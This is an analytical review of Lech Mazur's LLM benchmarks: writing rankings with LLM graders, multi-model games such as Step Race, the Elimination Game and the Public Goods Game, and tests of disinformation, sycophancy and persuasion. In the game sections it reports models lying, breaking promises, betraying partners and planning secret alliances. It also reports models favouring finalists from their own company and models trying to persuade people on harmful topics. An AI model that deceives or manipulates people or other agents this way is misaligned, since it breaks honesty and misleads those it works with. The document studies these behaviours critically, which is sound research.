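Systematic mistakes are worse, because adding more stories doesn't remove them. There is reason to expect some, since language models and non-expert readers tend to rate models' stories as more creative than people's, while experts tend to find them less novel and surprising. A general preference for machine-written stories wouldn't affect a ranking that includes only models, but a preference for the most typical ones would.

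Human readers don't provide a single correct ranking either. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that professionals' disagreements about creative work often reflect real differences in taste, not measurement error. They want evaluations to preserve those disagreements instead of averaging them. On that view, Mazur's ranking can help find models that write competently to a brief, but no single score could predict which one a particular reader will enjoy most.

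### Comparing stories in pairs

In April 2026, Mazur switched the main ranking from 0-to-10 grades to pairwise ratings. An LLM grader now picks the better of two stories written from the same ten elements and rates how much better it is. Absolute grades can bunch together near the top. Pairwise ratings avoid this problem because a grader that would give both stories an 8 may still pick one over the other.

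Models that compare two stories also tend to favor the one they see first. In Mazur's Position Bias test, models chose the first story 63 percent of the time on average, and they rated a story 0.26 points higher on a 7-point scale when it came first. Swapping the order changed the median model's choice in 45 percent of the cases where it made a clear choice both times. GPT-5.4 had the worst result, changing its choice in 66 percent of such cases.

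The writing benchmark therefore corrects for order. For example, if a grader usually favors the first story by 0.3 points and prefers a story by 0.5 when it comes first, the corrected margin is 0.2. *Judging the Judges* (2024) suggests that the problem may be smaller here than in Mazur's order test, because the bias depends largely on how much the two answers differ in quality. The order test compares two edits of one story, which are nearly equal, but stories by different models can differ widely in quality. For the same reason, a fixed correction would be too large for some pairs and too small for others.

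Mazur then combines the corrected margins into a rating based on a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed in the 1920s. The method places every model on a scale, and the further one model is above another, the more likely its story is to win. The average rating is zero. To estimate the uncertainty, Mazur repeatedly recalculates the ratings with random selections of stories and graders.

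The April snapshot has 23 entries, counting different reasoning settings separately. The table shows the top four, the bottom one and the highest-ranked Gemini model.

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% range | Chance of beating the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 4.04 | 3.79 to 4.35 | 92% |
| 2 | GPT-5.4 (medium) | 3.63 | 3.37 to 3.91 | 89% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.34 | 3.17 to 3.47 | 87% |
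| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.15 | 2.69 to 3.61 | 85% |
| 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | −0.71 | −0.92 to −0.47 | 40% |
| 23 | Grok 4.20 (beta) | −5.72 | −5.93 to −5.51 | 2% |

The gap between top and bottom is very large, but the order of the leaders is less certain. Mazur also calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, another standard method for paired comparisons, which puts Opus 4.7 second, ahead of GPT-5.4 at medium. Opus 4.7 refused 53 of the 400 writing prompts, and Mazur rated only the stories it completed. Its rating is inaccurate if it would have done unusually well or badly on the prompts it refused.

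He had also compared only 134 of the 253 possible pairs of models directly. The ranking of the other pairs depends on indirect evidence, such as how both models did against a third. Gemini models were among the graders, but Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in the bottom half, so there is no obvious sign that they favored their own family.

On May 27, 2026, Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* listed GPT-5.5 at extra high reasoning in first place, with a rating of 3.2. GPT-5.4 at extra high was second, also at 3.2 after rounding, down from 4.04 in April. The list now had 25 entries, and adding strong models lowers the other ratings because the average has to stay at zero. Two newcomers rated around 4 would lower the others by about 0.3, so the rest of the drop probably came from new comparisons or a change in the scale. A pairwise rating only compares a model with the others in the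 same snapshot, so the drop doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 had become a worse writer, and readers can't use these ratings to measure progress between snapshots.

### Epoch AI's "Flawed" label

Epoch AI included the writing benchmark in its collection but now labels it "Flawed" and no longer updates the data. Epoch's latest figures are from the August 8, 2025 leaderboard, which covered 50 models.

Epoch AI explains the freeze but not the label. Its index of AI capabilities needs scores that correspond to a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The new ratings have no such scale, and a model's rating can change when other models join. That makes them unsuitable for the index, as chess ratings would be, but it doesn't mean the test compares stories badly.

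Epoch AI doesn't explain the label on the benchmark's page. The label could refer to the use of LLM graders, the difficulty of measuring creativity, or something else, so by itself it adds little to the evidence about the graders.

The switch to pairwise ratings can't explain why the data stop in August 2025. Epoch AI describes that month's leaderboard as the last to use absolute grades, but Mazur's archive contains a fourth version with 0-to-10 grades from April 2026. The longer rubric and the power mean might explain the freeze, since they made later grades hard to compare with the originals, but Epoch AI doesn't mention either.

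## Games and arguments between models

Mazur's games don't need graders, because the rules determine who wins. But the rules may also reward lying, which makes a win harder to interpret. A high score in such a game is mainly evidence of how well a model can mislead others when lying is rewarded or requested. It is weaker evidence of how readily the model misleads others when the task doesn't call for it.

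### How TrueSkill works

Microsoft Research developed TrueSkill to match players on Xbox Live. The system gives each player an estimated skill, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. After a game, μ rises for players who did better than expected and falls for those who did worse, and σ shrinks as the evidence builds up. Leaving ties aside, the chance that player A finishes ahead of player B is

P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

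Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and β measures how much a player's performance varies from game to game. Mazur sets β at 4.17, so a model rated one point above another should finish ahead only about 57 percent of the time.

The classic version of TrueSkill uses only the final standings, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and the rating doesn't show whether the winner lied. Mazur also starts the ratings at 3 in Step Race, 5 in the Elimination Game and 10 in the Public Goods Game, so ratings can't be compared across games.

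### Step Race

Each game has three players. Before each turn they exchange up to six rounds of public messages, then each secretly picks 1, 3 or 5 steps. Players who pick the same number don't move. The finish line is between 16 and 24 steps away, and if several players cross it on the same turn, the one who has gone furthest wins.

If both opponents pick at random, each avoids a given number two times in three, so a pick is unique with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Picking 5 then gains 5 × 4/9 = 2.22 steps on average, picking 3 gains 1.33 and picking 1 gains 0.44. Picking 5 remains the best choice until each opponent picks it about 44 percent of the time, assuming they split their other picks evenly.

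Honest players who took turns with 1, 3 and 5 would go faster, averaging 3 steps a round.

Mazur used 5,185 games to rate 75 entries in his snapshot of December 8, 2025. GPT-5 led with a rating of 5.49, followed by o3 with 5.32, GPT-5.1 with 5.29 and Gemini 3 Pro with 5.03. GPT-5 won 64 percent of its games, compared with the one third expected if all three players were equal.

Seven of the entries are simple programs that never speak. One of them, Silent Greedy, always picks 5. It won 42 percent of its games and ranked 26th with a rating of 2.96, above 43 of the 68 language model entries.

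Each rating is uncertain by about 0.7, so the difference between two ratings is uncertain by about 1.0. Silent Greedy is within 1.0 of every entry from 7th to 40th, so its exact rank means little. Only the top four are ahead of it by more than twice the uncertainty. Most models therefore did not clearly benefit from being able to talk and adapt.

Even these uncertainties are rough. They should shrink considerably as a model plays more games, but the uncertainty is 0.74 for Kimi K2 Thinking after 95 games and 0.70 for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning after 735.

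Silent Greedy may do well because an opponent has to give up its own move to block it. The opponent can do this only by also picking 5, which lets the third player advance. Each opponent therefore does better if the other one blocks, and threats have no effect because the program ignores the conversation.

A program that never speaks, and so can't lie, beats most models, although Mazur writes that winning requires "knowing when to lie". A middling score is therefore no sign of deceit, but there is more reason to suspect deceit among the top models. Mazur's profile of GPT-5 describes it proposing fair rotations, threatening to collide with anyone who takes 5, and then breaking its own rule once to finish. The profile doesn't count broken promises, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's lead comes from lying and how much from better calculation. Having GPT-5 play without speaking would help separate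 the two.

Models make false promises in this game. Claude Opus 4.5 summed up one round with "We all agreed on 3s, and we all picked 5." Gemini 3 Pro may have been either confused or trying to trick an opponent when it urged it to "let the human win or tie", since there were no humans in the game. Mazur selected these lines because they were entertaining, so they don't show how common such behavior is. He calls his prompts very straightforward, which suggests that the models chose these tactics themselves, but the rules gave them a motive to deceive.

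### Elimination Game

Eight models play in Lech Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark*. In each round, every model makes one public statement of up to 80 words and ranks the others as partners for private talks. Pairs then message each other in three short exchanges, and all players vote in secret to eliminate one player. When two remain, they make final statements, and the eliminated players choose the winner.

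Lying is riskier here than in Step Race because the victims vote at the end. In Mazur's summaries of the voting, jurors often rejected finalists who seemed manipulative or self-serving and preferred those who seemed to have integrity. A model can therefore do well by being honest or by hiding its lies, and its rating doesn't show which it did.

Mazur also measures how often a model betrays a private chat partner. This comes closer to measuring a model's inclination to deceive, but voting against a partner is deceptive only if the model had led the partner to expect otherwise. Since only two players reach the final, a model that survives long will probably have to vote against a player it has talked to.

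The logs contain clear examples of planned deception. *A Game of Bots* (2025), a blog post by a reader of the logs, quotes Claude 3.7 Sonnet planning to keep an alliance strong in private while its members "appear distant publicly". The blogger sampled 100 messages and asked a language model for the scariest, so the post's examples are far from typical. As the post notes, the logs show what models would do "if told to survive", so they are limited evidence of what models are inclined to do without that instruction.

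On March 9, 2025, GPT-4.5 led the 24 models with a rating of 6.675, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning had 6.664. Both ratings had uncertainties of nearly 0.3, so the two models were effectively tied. Gemini 2.0 Flash came last with 3.222.

### Is "social reasoning" one ability?

Mazur says that both games involve social reasoning, but GPT-4.5 ranked only 66th in Step Race. Its rank fell partly because many of the models above it came out after the Elimination Game snapshot. A fairer comparison uses only the 19 models on both leaderboards, and the table shows how some of them rank within that group.

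| Model | Reasoning | Elimination Game (of 19) | Step Race (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No | 1 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning on) | Yes | 2 | 5 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 6 | 2 |
| o1 | Yes | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | No | 17 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 18 | 3 |

GPT-4.5 is still near the bottom in Step Race. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between the two games is about 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. With so few models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, but even then the rankings would differ substantially.

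The six reasoning models in the group take the top six places in Step Race but range from 2nd to 18th in the Elimination Game. Step Race has three possible moves and a visible score, so there is a lot to calculate. In the Elimination Game, a model has to persuade the others to keep it, and looking calculating can hurt its chances. According to Mazur's summary of QwQ-32B's first-round exits, other players saw its calculating approach as a threat.

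The opponents may still account for some of the mismatch. The older models' Step Race ratings come partly from games against newer models, and TrueSkill uses one number for a player's skill against everyone. That number may not describe a model well if it does well against weak players but badly against strong ones. Even so, these results don't give good grounds for calling either leaderboard a general ranking of social reasoning.

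### Comparison with Agent Island

Agent Island, the 2026 study by Murphy, uses a similar game with newer models. Seven players talk privately, make public pitches and vote someone out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose between the two finalists.

The main difference is that Murphy's scoring counts only first place, while Mazur's uses the whole finishing order. Murphy gives each model a skill λ, and its chance of winning a game is its λ divided by the sum of all seven players' λs. Mazur learns more from each game, but his method also rewards a model for lasting until third place without ever winning.

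In 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 had a skill rating of 5.64, well ahead of GPT-5.2 at 3.10. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 percent, compared with the 14 percent expected if all seven players in a game were equally skilled. The 95 percent range for its rating is wide, from 3.73 to 7.97.

Murphy also found that voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company, even though the players had anonymous names. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI models and 3.7 points for Anthropic models, though the Anthropic result could be chance. Five of the 24 models in Mazur's Elimination Game snapshot came from OpenAI. If they had a similar bias, it could easily account for GPT-4.5's lead of a hundredth of a point. But Murphy tested mostly newer models, so nobody has shown that these five had that bias.

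### Public Goods Game

In Lech Mazur's *PGG-Bench*, five models start with 20 tokens each and play ten rounds. In each round, they exchange public messages, then decide how much to contribute to a common fund, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the players share it equally. Each token contributed returns 0.32 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.68. A free-rider keeps its own tokens and still gets an equal share of the fund. After each payout, a player can spend up to 10 tokens to punish one other player, who loses three tokens for each one spent, up to a limit.

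If all five players contributed everything and nobody punished anyone, each would finish with about 2,200 tokens. The 18 models on the early 2025 leaderboard averaged between 80 and 237 tokens.

Mazur's prompts partly explain this. They tell models to maximize their tokens *relative to others*, and a player who contributes a token falls one token further behind each player who doesn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning had the highest average, 237 tokens, but ranked only 13th, while o1 ranked first with an average of 154. Claude was generous, so its partners also did well, and a few very high-scoring games raised its average.

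Mazur had hoped that training on this test might teach models not to overvalue selfishness. Training on its score would instead teach them to finish ahead of the other players, which only sometimes requires cooperation. Plain selfishness didn't win either, since DeepSeek R1 contributed the least and ranked 12th.

Exchanging messages helped the models cooperate. Contributions rose in the middle rounds when the models had messages, but without messages contributions fell from 37 percent of tokens at the start to 25 percent by the ninth round, and the rate of punishment more than doubled.

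Other researchers have found less cooperation as models have advanced. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in a related game, where players could pay to encourage cooperation or punish defection. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Defectors can't be punished later in a one-round game, so this result doesn't show how the same models would play Mazur's ten-round game. But it is a reason not to assume they would cooperate as much as his early 2025 models did.

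### Producing and resisting disinformation

lechmazur's *LLM Deceptiveness and Gullibility Benchmark* (2024) directly instructs models to mislead. Four models wrote about 19,000 questions based on recent articles, and Mazur kept only those that every model answered perfectly. Models then wrote arguments for wrong answers, and other models answered the questions again with these arguments in front of them. GPT-4o graded the answers on a five-point scale. Because every model had started with the right answer, any later mistakes probably came from the misleading arguments.

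The results cover only models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most effective at misleading others, with a score of 1.099, just ahead of Mistral Large 2 with 1.094. Claude 3 Opus was the hardest to mislead, with a vulnerability score of 0.277, and Gemma 2 27B was the easiest, with 1.435. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and o1-preview ranked in the top four both at misleading others and at resisting, which suggests that the two skills are related. Grok 2 was an exception, ranking fourth at misleading others but 13th at resisting.

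Mazur notes that some models often refuse to write disinformation, while others always comply, so a low score for producing it could mean weak arguments or frequent refusals. Reporting the refusal rate separately would distinguish the two. A high score is little evidence that a model is inclined to produce disinformation, because the models were following instructions.

Measuring a model's inclination to deceive requires varying its incentives. *DeceptionBench* (2025) compares how models behave under neutral conditions, with rewards and under coercion. It found that deception increased when the interaction reinforced it. Mazur's scores can't show whether a model lies only under pressure or also without it, and the two cases call for different precautions.

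### Sycophancy and persuasion

Mazur's March 2026 test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes closer to measuring inclination because it doesn't reward models for pleasing anyone. Each model judges 199 disputes twice, once as told by each side. A sycophantic model sides with both narrators, when a consistent judge would side with only one of them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost never sycophantic, siding with both narrators in only one dispute (0.5 percent). But it contradicted itself in another 42 disputes (21.1 percent) by rejecting both narrators. A judge who flipped a coin would side with both about as often as it rejected both, so Gemini's contradictions are more likely to come from a bias against whoever is telling the story than from random guessing.

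Grok 4.20 often declined to judge. That can be the right response when both people behaved badly or the story leaves out too much. A model that declines to judge also can't contradict itself, so sycophancy rates, like confabulation rates, need an accompanying count of refusals.

In the persuasion test from the same month, one model tries to change another's view over several turns. The test covers 15 models and 6,296 conversations, or about 30 for each pairing of persuader and listener if Mazur spread them evenly. Grok 4.20 hardly moved at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro was easily moved, even though it could resist a narrator's one-sided story, so a low sycophancy rate doesn't mean that a model will hold its position under sustained argument.

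In the disinformation test, a model that moves towards the argument is making a mistake, because the argument defends a wrong answer. But in an open debate, a listener should move if the argument is good, so the amount of movement alone doesn't show whether Grok's steadiness is sound judgment or stubbornness.

The persuaders were also following instructions, so their results show how convincing they are, not what they are willing to argue for. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measures willingness by recording whether models try to persuade people on conspiratorial or harmful topics. In August 2025, even the most cautious model it tested tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. In a follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had worsened.
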